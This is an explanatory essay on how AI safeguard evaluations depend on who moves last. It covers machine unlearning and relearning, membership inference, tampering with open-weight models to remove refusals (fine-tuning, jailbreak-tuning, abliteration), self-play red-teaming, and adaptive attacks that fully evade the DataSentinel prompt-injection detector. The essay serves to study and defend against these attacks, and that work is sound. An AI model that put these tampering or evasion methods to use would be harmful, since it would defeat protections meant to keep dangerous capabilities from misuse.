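A model's weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how it behaves. A developer that keeps them on its own servers can respond if unlearned material comes back. Once the developer publishes them, attackers have the last move for as long as anybody keeps a copy. A score taken straight after unlearning measures neither situation, because nobody has responded yet.

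McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, distinguish two aims of unlearning. One is to remove the trace of particular training data, often because privacy law lets people ask a company to delete their records. The ideal result is a model retrained from scratch without those records, but retraining usually costs too much. The other aim is to remove dangerous knowledge, such as virology useful for making a weapon. Developers often don't know which documents gave a model a dangerous skill, so they can't define success as matching a model retrained without those documents. Instead, they try to make the unwanted answers unlikely while changing everything else as little as possible. In both cases, the forget set is data representing what should be removed, and the retain set is data representing what should be kept.

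### Scores from before anybody responds

McKinney and colleagues tested their own method, K-FADE, on Zephyr-7B-β, a small open model. They used WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons. Accuracy on the biology questions fell from 64.3 to 30.1 percent, not far above the 25 percent that guessing would give. Accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell only from 58.4 to 57.2 percent.

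The team then trained the model for another 200 steps of eight texts each, and nearly all the lost accuracy came back. Two earlier methods, RMU and ELM, had reached similarly low scores, and training on Wikipedia articles was enough to undo them. K-FADE held up better against Wikipedia articles, but not against harmless biology papers. The 30.1 percent therefore comes from a static test, which measures what people will get if they ask the unaltered model ordinary questions, not what they will get if they can train it.

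A low score can go together with fast relearning, and Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, explain why. Let S be the model's score on the forbidden material and g the gradient of the attacker's training loss. A small training step of size η changes the weights by −ηg, so the score changes by about

−η × (∇S · g).

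Ordinary unlearning lowers S but doesn't limit this product, which determines how fast S rises when someone trains the model. Two models can give identical answers at release and still learn the forbidden material at very different speeds.

Li and colleagues used facts about fictional authors as the forbidden material and measured how much of it the model could reproduce. After the same further training, the score rose from 0.032 to 0.257 for RMU and from 0.112 to 0.326 for another method, NPO. The model had never learned these facts before, and the score covers the same facts the attacker trained it on. So the experiment tests how easily a model can be taught, not whether it would help an attacker who lacks the facts.

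Li and colleagues propose preparing the model before release so that forbidden material produces weaker gradients, and they report that this resists later training better than ordinary unlearning does. Weakening gradients may provide only limited protection. In a separate test, they controlled the attacker's training and blocked updates to the tenth of the channels in each layer that a trial run had identified as most sensitive, which reduced the attacker's gains by about 24 percent.

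### Forgotten or never seen?

When the aim is to remove particular data, testers usually ask whether an attacker can tell a forgotten record from one that the model never saw. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, set this out as a game, known as membership inference:

1. A challenger trains a model and then unlearns the forget set.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin. Depending on the result, it gives the attacker either a record from the forget set or a record that the model never trained on, together with the unlearned model.
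3. The attacker guesses which kind of record it has. It knows the training and unlearning methods and can collect similar data.

The attacker moves last because it chooses its guessing rule after the challenger has chosen an unlearning method. If unlearning worked perfectly, the attacker would guess right half the time.

Tu, Hu and Ma (2024) turn a similar game into a measure of quality in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*. An attacker's advantage is the difference between how often it answers "forgotten" for forgotten records and how often it does so for unseen ones. The quality of an unlearning method is 1 minus the largest advantage any efficient attacker can achieve. Choosing the method with the highest quality is therefore a minimax problem, like choosing between defenses D1 and D2 when the attacker responds last.

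An attacker's accuracy on a single forget set can mislead even if the unlearning is perfect. Suppose an attacker answers "forgotten" whenever the model is confident. If the forget set contains easy pictures and the unseen set hard ones, this attacker is always right, even against a model retrained from scratch. Swapping the two sets makes it always wrong. Tu and colleagues average over all such splits, so these effects cancel, and they prove that no attacker then has any advantage against a retrained model.

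As with jailbreak defenses, testers can try only the attacks they have, so a weak attack makes unlearning look more effective than it is.

### Attacks fitted to a single record

Many earlier privacy tests used one rule for all records, such as labelling a record "forgotten" whenever the model's error on it is below some threshold. Hayes and colleagues compared the best attack of this kind with one that they fitted to each record separately. To attack a picture, they trained many models of their own, some that learned the picture and then unlearned it, and others that were never trained on it. They then checked which group the target model resembled in its confidence about that picture.

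Before any unlearning, both attacks were right more than 78 percent of the time. The team then ran them on thousands of image classifiers that had each unlearned 200 pictures. With the two best unlearning methods, the general attack's accuracy fell below 55 percent, but the fitted attack's advantage over guessing was two to three times the general attack's. If the general attack scored 54 percent, for instance, the fitted one would score 58 to 62 percent. A company that tolerates 55 percent would pass the test with the general attack by 1 point and fail the one with the fitted attack by 3 to 7. The general attack was still useful for ranking the unlearning methods, since both attacks put them in a similar order.

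Unlearning did worse on a language model. Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 on 300 items they had written: random strings, invented private details, and false or adversarial answers. They then tried to make it unlearn one kind at a time. The fitted attack stayed above 80 percent accuracy on every kind except the random strings. For those, unlearning worked best after two passes through the data, but by the tenth pass the attack was as accurate as it had been before unlearning, because the model had become so bad at predicting the strings that they stood out.

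The team also tried to prepare for the fitted attack by no longer unlearning a random string once the model assigned it a probability as low as a model that had never seen it would. Many of the strings kept getting less likely anyway, probably because unlearning the others affected them too. The attack was still right more than 75 percent of the time.

### An auditor inside the unlearning method

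Di, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Machine Unlearning*, take the attacker's response into account from the start. They describe a Stackelberg game in which the unlearner commits to a model and an auditor responds with the membership-inference attack that works best against it. The unlearner chooses the weights that minimize

L + αM,

where L is the model's error on the retain set, M is how well the auditor can tell forgotten records from unseen ones, and α sets how much M matters.

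M is hard to lower because it depends on the auditor's best response, which changes with the weights. Di and colleagues use calculus to find how a small change in the weights would alter that response, which is possible because they chose simple auditors. The method can then adjust the weights step by step to lower both terms. Finding the best possible commitment is NP-hard in general, so the result is an approximation.

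The auditor also has to be fast, because if unlearning took longer than retraining, the company might as well retrain. For this reason, Di and colleagues consider neural-network auditors generally too slow. A real attacker doesn't have this time limit and can use far more computing power on a single record, as Hayes and colleagues did. A low M therefore means that the unlearner did well against the auditor it planned for, but a stronger attacker might still succeed.

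### Comparing the model before and after

A company's decision to unlearn can give an attacker new information. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (Fu, Naderloui and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who can query the model both before and after unlearning. In its version of the game, a record is equally likely to be forgotten, retained or unseen, so a random guess would be right a third of the time.

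In one test, their attack sorted 95.6 percent of the records correctly. The unlearning method in that test, SISA, splits the training data among several models and retrains only those that used the deleted records, so the deletion was exact. This result is consistent with the theorem by Tu and colleagues, because the attacker in their game sees only the new model. Retraining is perfect against that attacker, but an attacker who also has the old model's answers can look for records on which the answers changed. This is possible even after a company stops serving the old model, if somebody has saved its answers.

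Unlearning may also expose people who didn't ask for their data to be removed. Fu and colleagues applied an existing attack to one model at a time, using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. After full retraining, the share of retained records that the attack correctly identified as training data rose from 80.27 to 90.87 percent. The rise is hard to interpret without knowing how many unseen records the attack wrongly identified as training data before and after retraining.

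Hayes and colleagues found a similar effect with approximate unlearning. With one method, their attack became more confident about nearly 70 percent of the retained pictures, a harm that a test of only the forget set would miss. Many methods preserve accuracy by training further on the retain set, which can make the model fit those records more closely and so make them easier to recognize.

### Weights that nobody can recall

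When a model has dangerous knowledge, who moves last depends mainly on who controls the weights. A company that hosts its model can keep patching it and can decide whether customers may train it. Anyone who downloads a released model can remove the filters and train it privately for as long as they like. The developer can publish a safer version, but attackers can keep using the old one. Like photos already posted, the old copies also have to withstand attacks invented later.

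In Majumdar and Chavan's model of deterrence, releasing weights amounts to setting the repair rate μ to zero. An exploit then works indefinitely, so the deterrence condition fails however high the company's discovery rate was. (The attacker's gain isn't really unlimited, since a tampered model loses value as better models appear.)

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *TAMPERBENCH* that the developer of an open-weight model can use only defenses that it builds in before release. This rules out many defenses, including methods that restrict how a customer can fine-tune a model and methods that repair the model after fine-tuning, because both require somebody to control the training.

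TamperBench is a program for testing such models against attackers who can change them. The team ran it on 21 open-weight models, five of which included defenses against tampering. It used nine kinds of tampering:

- ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data, either of all the weights or with LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small add-on
- fine-tuning on harmful data, again either of all the weights or with LoRA
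- multilingual fine-tuning
- three kinds of jailbreak-tuning, known as backdoor, style-modulation and competing-objectives
- an embedding attack, which changes the model's internal signals while it runs

The team tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. They kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than 10 percent. The attacker therefore moved last and could tune its attack to the model. A grader scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was, so the result is an average grade rather than an attack success rate.

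Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Competing-objectives jailbreak-tuning worked best on 14 of the 21 models, averaging 0.84, but plain fine-tuning on harmful data was nearly as effective, at 0.82 when all the weights were updated and 0.81 with LoRA. Even harmless fine-tuning weakened the safeguards, so a user can undo some of a developer's work without intending to. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average score after the two kinds of harmless fine-tuning was 0.35.

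The built-in defenses achieved little. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it also cut the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 45 percent to about 18 percent. Another defense, CRL, kept the model useful but lowered the worst score only from 0.88 to 0.87.

Hossain and colleagues also tested defenses tuned for a particular attack. They limited an attacker to 64 training steps with 2 percent harmful data, found its best settings against the undefended model, and tuned two defenses against that attack. They then let the attacker choose new settings for the defended model. In the best case, tuning the defense lowered the score from 0.56 to 0.07. Without the limits on steps and data, the score was at least 0.82 for every defense they tuned.

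The attacker responded last in both cases, so the order of moves can't explain the difference between 0.07 and 0.82. The defender had prepared for an attacker with limited resources but faced one without those limits. A company can enforce such limits on a model it hosts by capping how much customers may train it, but it can't do so once it releases the weights.

These results concern refusal. Tampering may remove a model's refusals, but it can't easily supply knowledge that the model lacks, so successful unlearning could in principle resist tampering better. The K-FADE experiment is more direct evidence on unlearning, and most of the knowledge came back there too. Most TamperBench models also have 8 billion parameters or fewer, though a few tests on models with 32 and 70 billion gave scores from 0.86 to 0.93.

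### When the developer can unlearn again

A company can let customers fine-tune its model without giving them the weights. The customer sends data, the company trains the model on it, and the customer uses the result through the company's servers. The company can repeat the unlearning after the customer's training, and McKinney and colleagues show that this can take little compute.

K-FADE looks for a change in the weights that makes the forget set as unlikely as possible without changing the model's answers on the retain set by more than a fixed amount. The direction of this change is

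G⁻¹g.

Here g is the gradient that most quickly raises the model's error on the forget set, and the matrix G measures how much changes in the weights alter the model's answers on the retain set. Suppose the model has only two weights, and raising either would increase the error on the forget set equally, but the second affects the answers on the retain set 100 times as strongly, as measured by G. The update then changes the first weight 100 times as much as the second.

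The company saves the total change and later adds it to the customer's model:

customer's model + (unlearned model − original model).

Adding the saved change takes one addition per weight, so the company doesn't have to run the unlearning method again. In the experiments, this lowered accuracy on the biology questions again, even for models that the team had fine-tuned on part of the forget set. The change from K-FADE worked considerably better than those from RMU and ELM. But it recovered only some of the original effect, so a company would have to measure the remaining effect before relying on it.

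The company now acts after the customer's training, but it doesn't yet use the full advantage of moving last, because the saved change is the same whatever the customer did. A customer who expects the change could look for training data that still works after the company adds it, and the experiments didn't include such a customer. The company could respond to each customer's training by testing the fine-tuned model after adding the change, then unlearning again from scratch or refusing to serve the model if the score is still too high. The customer could still try different prompts on the finished model, so the company also needs the usual defenses against jailbreaks.

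None of this helps with released weights. An attacker who has them won't add the change, and McKinney and colleagues say that K-FADE isn't an effective defense in that case.

### Tampering that has to leave the model useful

Attackers usually want a model that is both willing to help and good enough to be worth using. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, include this in a Stackelberg game. The defender commits to a change in the weights and publishes the model. The attacker sees it and chooses the attack that maximizes

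A − λ × max(τ − U, 0) − c.

A is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the tampered model answers. U is how useful the model still is, τ is the usefulness the attacker needs, λ is the penalty for falling below τ, and c is the cost of the attack. The paper defines a capability-constrained attack success rate as the highest A among attacks that leave U at or above τ.

The choice of τ can decide whether a defense passes. Suppose three attacks are possible against some released model:

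| Attack | Attack success rate | Usefulness left, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 20% | 7.5 |
| Medium | 65% | 6 |
| Heavy | 90% | 2.5 |

If an attacker needs a usefulness of 7, only the light attack counts, and with a tolerance of 30 percent the safety margin is +10 points. If 5 is enough, the medium attack counts and the margin is −35 points.

TamperBench's limit on how much accuracy a model may lose is a constraint of the same kind. Harmfulness scores rose further when Hossain and colleagues allowed a 20 percent loss instead of 10. With no limit, one attack reduced a model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 59 to 18 percent, and a model that damaged may comply with every request but give little help. Some limit is therefore reasonable, but an average over many subjects may be the wrong measure, because an attacker who wants help with one subject doesn't care whether the model has forgotten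 the others.

Muhamed and colleagues designed their defense against abliteration, which removes an internal signal that a model relies on to refuse requests. Abliteration needs no training. The defense adds strong decoy signals to the model so that the attacker removes those instead. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it lowered the success rate of standard abliteration from 85.1 to 1.8 percent. Against an attacker who repeated the procedure for up to eight rounds, looking for whatever signal remained, the worst rate was 65 percent. With a tolerance of 30 percent, the margin falls from about +28 points to −35. (The 65 percent comes from a version with more varied decoys, so the two rates don't belong to exactly the same defense.)

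During this attack, the model's conversation score never fell below 5.82 out of 10, compared with 7.89 for the original model. The capability-constrained rate against this attack is therefore the full 65 percent for any τ up to 5.82. Three defenses that rely on further training had similar worst rates, from 58 to 75 percent. One of them, ReFAT, had low rates early on partly because the attack ruined the model, whose conversation score fell to 2.46 after the first round.

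Muhamed and colleagues assume that the attacker knows about the defense but doesn't fine-tune the model and doesn't have the original version. Ruling out fine-tuning excludes the attacks that worked best in TamperBench. Assuming that the attacker lacks the original is reasonable when a developer adds the defense before the first release, but not when a website adds it to a model people can already download elsewhere, because an attacker can get the undefended version and tamper with that.

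### Does a higher cost count as a safety margin?

The argument for considering how much effort an attack takes is that most people who misuse a model will probably take the easiest route. Muhamed and colleagues defend their choice of attacker by saying that people mostly strip safeguards with public tools that need no training. A defense against those tools could still be worth having, even if it stops only casual attackers.

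Only one person has to tamper with a model, because others can then download the result. Muhamed and colleagues cite an audit that found more than 8,600 collections of uncensored models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The relevant measure is therefore the resources needed by the most capable person willing to share a tampered model, rather than by a typical user. Sharing is a much bigger problem for released weights than for a hosted chatbot, where the company can patch a jailbreak after somebody publishes it.

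Estimates of the effort needed to tamper with a model also tend to be too high. According to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, developers of defenses often report that their models resist thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning. When other teams tested such defenses, the best withstood only several hundred steps. Attack methods will also improve while the released weights stay the same, so the effort needed can only fall.

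Making a released model harder to tamper with does protect people in one case, when tampering becomes harder than getting the same abilities another way, for instance by training a different open model. An attacker would then have no reason to tamper with the released model, and its release would add little to the danger. Resistance to a few hundred training steps falls far short of this, unless other models already offer the same abilities, in which case the defense makes little difference.

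Short of that point, it is better to treat the resources an attack requires as a condition on the safety margin than to add them to the margin as if they were a lower attack success rate. Muhamed and colleagues' defense has a margin of about +28 points against one round of abliteration and −35 against up to eight. The positive figure is useful only to somebody with good reason to think attackers will stop after one round, and nothing makes them stop when the weights are public.

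## Can training against a simulated attacker replace a test in which a real one moves last?

Training against a simulated attacker can make a model much harder to attack, but it doesn't replace a test in which a real attacker moves last. A simulated attacker searches only some of the possible attacks, and most of its search happens while the model is still changing. A low attack success rate in training therefore means only that the model resists the attacks found during training.

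Researchers call this approach adversarial training. It tries to solve the minimax problem from the earlier example, in which the company looks for the defense whose worst attack succeeds least often:

min over d of max over a of L(d, a).

The inner part searches for the attack a that works best against the current defense d, and the outer part changes the defense to resist that attack. The company can read the answer from the table when there are only two defenses and two attacks. For a language model, the defense consists of billions of weights and the attack can be any text, so developers use an attack program or a second language model to search for attacks and adjust the weights in small steps.

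A search that misses attacks can make the defense look safer than it is, both in a test and in training. In training, it also affects which defense the company builds. A search limited to A1, for instance, would lead the company to build D1, the worse choice when the attacker moves last.

### Three training schedules

In the simplest schedule, developers collect a fixed set of attacks and then train the model to resist them, so the defender moves last, as in a static test. Nasr and colleagues broke three trained defenses, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, almost every time. They compare these defenses to image classifiers trained on precomputed or weak attacks. They say training gave image classifiers meaningful protection only when developers searched for new attacks during training, and only against the kinds of attack they searched for.

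With alternating updates, developers freeze the model while the attacker trains against it, then freeze the attacker while the model trains, and repeat. Each side moves last in turn. This approximates the order in deployment if the attacker gets close to its best response before each small change to the model. If both sides make large changes, they can cycle through the same strategies. For example, if the company starts with D1, the attacker switches to A2, the company switches to D2, the attacker switches to A1, and the company returns to D1. The attack success rate is 10 or 20 percent after each of the company's turns and 60 or 80 percent after each of the attacker's. A company that stopped after its own turn could report 10 percent without having improved its defense.

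In simultaneous self-play, the attacker and defender both update after every batch of attempts, each against the other's previous version. This approximates a game with simultaneous moves. If the game is zero-sum and training reaches an equilibrium, the minimax theorem implies that the attacker would gain nothing by moving last.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model that OpenAI trained by self-play, using about as much computing as the reinforcement learning for its recent production models. In smaller experiments, the attacker's success rate dipped when the defender learned to resist a strategy and recovered when the attacker found another. Later versions of the attacker were nearly always better than earlier ones at breaking every version of the defender, so the two sides weren't just cycling through the same strategies. Self-play also produced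 more robust defenders than training against attackers that didn't learn.

### What an equilibrium would guarantee

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* describes Self-RedTeam, a method that applies self-play to jailbreaks. One language model plays both sides. As the attacker, it rewrites a request to mislead the defender, and as the defender, it answers. A judge model labels whether the answer is harmful and whether it is a refusal, and both sides' rewards depend on these labels. Half of the requests are harmless, so a defender that refuses everything loses points.

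The paper proves that a defender at Nash equilibrium answers every prompt safely. In the proof, an unsafe answer scores −1, a safe one scores at least 0, and a refusal scores 0.

1. Suppose the equilibrium defender answers some prompt unsafely. An attacker that always sends this prompt holds the defender's score to −1.
2. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well as that, so the defender's expected score at equilibrium is also −1.
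3. A defender that refuses everything would score 0. The equilibrium defender would therefore gain by switching, which contradicts the definition of an equilibrium.

The guarantee needs three things:

- A safe answer must be available for every prompt. A chatbot can always refuse, but an agent that stops halfway through a task may already have done damage.
- The judge must be right, because "safe" in the theorem means that the judge gives the answer a score of at least 0.
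- Training must actually reach the equilibrium, over all possible prompts. The theorem describes the equilibrium but doesn't show that training gets there.

The proof also assumes that the defender always gives the same answer to the same prompt. If its answers vary, the guarantee covers only their average score. If safe answers to some prompt score 0.25 and unsafe ones score −1, a defender could answer unsafely one time in five and still average 0. An equilibrium can allow this if the attacker never sends that prompt, since the defender then gains nothing by answering it better.

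*MAGIC* closes this gap with a stricter kind of equilibrium, in which the defender must give a best response to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. A best response never includes an answer that scores worse than a refusal, so every answer the defender might give is safe. But this equilibrium is even harder to reach through training, because the defender can learn only from the prompts it receives.

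Even a perfect equilibrium might not be useful. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) shows that refusing everything can also be an equilibrium. If the attacker sends only prompts for which no answer scores better than a refusal, the defender gains nothing by answering, and the attacker can't push the defender's score below 0. In practice, Self-RedTeam didn't produce a model that refuses everything. Its version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, still complied with at least 96 percent of the harmless requests in two tests.

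### Four measurements of the same method

Three later teams also tested Self-RedTeam on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and at least two of them used the weights its developers had released. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) reports one of these tests. The table shows the share of prompts that produced a harmful answer before and after training. WildJailbreak contains disguised harmful requests, and DAN contains jailbreaks that people shared online.

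| Tested by | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam's developers | 86% → 49% | 39% → 22% |
| Paulus and colleagues | 70% → 41% | 36% → 36% |
| *MAGIC* | 70% → 44% | 33% → 32% |
| La Malfa and colleagues | 90% → 73% | 61% → 42% |

All four teams found a clear improvement on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the plain requests that Self-RedTeam trained on. On DAN, two of the three later teams found almost no improvement. The teams used different judge models and settings, which probably explains much of the disagreement. The disagreement is also a reason for caution about the theorem, because one judge may rate a defender safe when another does not.

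These prompts were fixed in advance. Self-RedTeam was also tested against attack programs that adapt to the model. Training reduced the success rate of PAIR, which keeps rewriting a single prompt, from 30.5 to 18.5 percent, and that of X-Teaming from 88 to 80 percent. At an equilibrium with a perfect judge, both rates would be zero. Yet late in training, the judge rated nearly all of the defender's answers to its own training attacker as harmless. The defender had learned to beat that attacker, which is much easier than reaching an equilibrium.

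### Giving each side its own model

La Malfa and colleagues blame some of Self-RedTeam's weakness on using one set of weights for both sides. In simplified form, each exchange changes the weights in the direction

r × (∇ log probability of the answer − ∇ log probability of the prompt),

where r is the defender's score. When the defender resists an attack, r is positive, so the model becomes more likely to give that answer and less likely to write that attack. Both changes happen in the same weights, so learning to defend can make the model worse at attacking. A falling attack success rate may then mean that the attacks have become weak.

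An alternative to Self-RedTeam freezes the original model and trains separate small add-ons for the attacker and the defender. In tests with 100 harmful requests against the same original models, Self-RedTeam's attackers succeeded 18 percent of the time at 3 billion parameters and 9 percent at 7 billion, while the separately trained attackers succeeded 35 and 24 percent of the time. When each method's attacker faced the other's defender, Self-RedTeam's attackers succeeded 6 percent of the time at both sizes, and the separately trained attackers succeeded 17 to 18 percent of the time.

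A stronger training attacker didn't always produce a safer defender, though. At 14 billion parameters, Self-RedTeam did better on five of seven tests with harmful prompts. But it changed all the model's weights, while the add-ons had only about 2 percent as many parameters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the two sides.

AdvGame, a method from Paulus and colleagues, uses separate models for the attacker and defender and abandons the zero-sum game. They argue that in a zero-sum game, an attacker can win too easily by making the defender produce gibberish. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. This may give the defender more useful practice, but the minimax theorem no longer applies, so even at equilibrium the defender has prepared for an attacker with these particular goals rather than for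 the worst possible attack.

MAGIC also uses separate models, but it alternates between training the attacker and the defender. The attacker first learns 20 ways of rewriting requests, before this alternating training begins. Both AdvGame and MAGIC beat Self-RedTeam on most tests, but their results also depend on whether the attack can adapt. This table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The last column gives the result of the most successful adaptive attack against that model.

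| Tested by | Training | Fixed prompts | Best adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulus and colleagues | None | 31.6% | 61.6% |
| | Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 40.9% |
| | AdvGame | 4.7% | 25.3% |
| *MAGIC* | None | 25.6% | 75.0% |
| | Self-RedTeam | 19.4% | 66.9% |
| | MAGIC | 13.4% | 54.7% |

With a tolerance of 30 percent, AdvGame's safety margin falls from +25.3 points on fixed prompts to +4.7 under the most successful attack tested, and MAGIC's falls from +16.6 to −24.7. These figures don't show that AdvGame is better, because the two papers used different fixed prompts and different attacks. MAGIC's worst result came from AutoDAN-Turbo, which Paulus and colleagues didn't run on AdvGame. AdvGame's worst result came from GCG, a gradient-based attack that often produces unreadable text. AdvGame trains only against readable attacks, and it did slightly worse on GCG than Self-RedTeam (25.3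 percent against 23.4).

It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from letting the attacker keep learning. When Paulus and colleagues stopped the attacker from getting better at jailbreaking, AdvGame's failure rate on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5 to 16.6 percent. But it rose to 30.8 percent when the judge scored each answer alone instead of comparing two, so the judging method mattered more. In *MAGIC*, the version with a frozen attacker failed less often on WildJailbreak than the full method (12.7 percent against 19.8), but it was also less useful, complying with 81 percent of the harmless requests in one test, compared with 94.5 percent for the full method.

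The attacker's ability may also matter. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trained the same 7-billion-parameter defender against attackers of two sizes, and the larger attacker produced the more robust defender. All these comparisons used standard benchmark prompts, so they are weak evidence of how each defender would do against an attacker trained against the finished model.

### Data Sentinel's narrow search

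DataSentinel (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) is a good test case because its training was explicitly meant to solve a minimax problem, yet the detector still missed attacks that a stronger search found. The detector flags any text that stops it from repeating a secret word. It was deliberately trained to be easy to distract, so that planted instructions would stop it from repeating the word and be detected.

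The inner search looked for planted text that would redirect the main model while still letting the detector repeat the word. The outer update then trained the detector to stop repeating the word when that text was present and to keep repeating it when the text was clean. Liu and colleagues reported that the detector raised almost no false alarms and missed at most 7 percent of existing attacks in any setting. They also wrote three adaptive attacks. The detector missed at most 6 percent of these, except when the user's task and the attacker's were both sentiment analysis, where it missed 87 percent.

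Nasr and colleagues then attacked Data Sentinel with reinforcement learning. They used two different tasks, sentiment analysis and spam detection, and tried to make a model assigned one do the other. The detector missed every attack, even though this should have been the easier case for it. The main model did the attacker's task with more than 80 percent accuracy, about as well as with no defense. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) also reports a 100 percent failure rate in an example with an adaptive attack.

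The search in training had covered too few attacks:

- It could change only a short string, called a separator, between the user's data and the planted instruction. One separator had to work for every example in a round.
- It ran for three rounds of ten steps each. The search method was GCG, which originally took 500 steps to find one short string.
- All the examples came from a single kind of task, summarizing text.
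- Each round ended with an update to the detector, so the search never attacked the final version.

Nasr and colleagues found attacks that blurred the difference between the two tasks, which changing a separator is unlikely to do. Liu and colleagues had acknowledged that using one separator might weaken the simulated attacker, but thought their later tests showed that this didn't matter. Those tests did attack the finished detector, and one of them could change the whole text. However, that test ran for only 50 steps, and attacking the finished detector is not enough if the attack is weak.

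Nasr and colleagues used the secret word in their scoring, which may help explain why their search did better than the attacks in Liu and colleagues' final tests, where the attacker didn't have the word. But this can't explain why the training missed these attacks, since the simulated attacker in training had the word too.

A wider search might not have fixed Data Sentinel. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) argues that the flaw is in the idea of testing a detector with a known answer, and that fine-tuning or adversarial training can't easily fix it. If so, the case resembles the earlier table with attack A3 added, where the defender had no good option against that attack. A better search would have revealed the problem before release but not solved it.

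### Attacking the finished model

The proper check is to freeze the final model and any filters it will use, then have an attacker that played no part in the training optimize against them. This attacker should have at least as large a budget as the one used in training, and preferably a different search method. A different judge should decide which attacks succeeded, with people checking a sample, so that the test doesn't repeat the training judge's mistakes.

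OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, which trained on attacks from GPT-Red, come close to this but don't fully meet it. Wallace and colleagues tested the model in three ways:

- They replayed prompt injections that people had written for a contest in 2025. None succeeded.
- They let GPT-Red attack GPT-5.6 in scenarios from the same contest and revise its attacks after seeing the results. Its average success rate was below 4 percent.
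- They tried GPT-Red's strongest attacks, which they had kept out of the training, and kinds of task that the training had also left out. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50 percent and 89 percent of attacks, depending on the set.

The contest attacks are a static test. In the second test, GPT-Red moved last within each attempt. But the defender, GPT-5.6, had the last move in training, because it had trained on GPT-Red's attacks while GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. In the third test, strong attacks still got through, although grading errors may account for some of the failures.

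A fresh attacker would also train against GPT-5.6 itself, and results from Wallace and colleagues suggest this could matter. When they trained an early attacker against nine frozen models, the attacks it found for one model often failed against the others. Attackers that trained against a single frozen defender became good at beating that defender and worse at beating others. Such specialization is a drawback in a general tool for finding weaknesses, but a tester wants it when only one model is about to ship.

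Such attackers also tend to settle on a few strategies, so a tester should train several from different starting points. Training one on the scale of GPT-Red would be expensive. Starting from GPT-Red's weights would save much of the cost, but the new attacker might miss the same attacks. Wallace and colleagues note that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider, which is a good reason to include human attackers too.

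The developer can still use the attacks from this test to improve the model, but then needs to test the new version against a fresh attacker.

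## How should an evaluation state its order of moves, and how should a reader correct a reported margin?

An evaluation should state which side could still change its choice after seeing the other's, and how many tries the attacker had. A reader can then compare the test with deployment. If attackers will have more knowledge or more chances to adapt than the testers had, the reported safety margin is an upper limit on the real one. To estimate the real margin, the reader needs the result of an adaptive test, because no formula converts a rate measured with static attacks into a rate for adaptive ones.

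### A short reporting form

Gilmer and colleagues wanted researchers to state the attacker's goals, knowledge and possible actions, as well as who moves first. The form below includes these items and adds repair, effort and expiry, which matter for systems that companies keep updating.

| Entry | What the evaluation should state |
|---|---|
| Commitments | The exact model, filters and thresholds, when the developer fixed them, and when the attackers fixed their attacks |
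| Knowledge | What the defender had seen of the attacks, and what the attackers had seen of the defense, including its design, keys and replies |
| Revision | Who could change their choice during the test, and how fast |
| Effort | Attempts per goal, computing or money spent, number of attackers and their search methods |
| Success | What counted as a success, who judged it, and whether the rate is per attempt or per goal |
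| Harm before repair | Whether an attack still counts if the defender blocked it later |
| Expiry | The date or event after which nobody should rely on the result |

If a defense never changes, as with a released model, an attack that works against it will keep working, so a failed result stays valid. A pass stops being valid when the developer changes the model, the filter or a threshold, when somebody publishes a better attack, or when the models that attackers use improve. Nobody knows how long a pass usually lasts, so a fixed expiry date would be as arbitrary as the one-month response time in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, which they call an arbitrary stand-in. It seems better to list the events that would invalidate a result and add an expiry date as a backstop.

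### What official guidance asks for

The closest official match to this form is UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, published in February 2025. It recommends that developers take five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, ideally naming the attackers considered and any assumptions.
2. List the planned safeguards, including measures that keep the others effective over time.
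3. Gather evidence, for instance from red-teaming, static tests or automated attacks, and have third parties collect or assess it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, since new jailbreaks may appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim.

A developer could fit most of the form into these steps. But as UK AISI summarizes them, the steps don't include reporting whether attackers saw the finished defense, how many attempts they had, or whether harm before a repair counts. The summary lists both static tests and red-teaming as possible evidence, so a reader may not learn which one supports a claim. UK AISI expected to update its advice, but the page for the full paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, shows no revision.

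NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI evaluation, issued best practices for automated evaluations in July 2026. They don't fill the gap, because they exclude red-team tests of safeguards and the interpretation of results.

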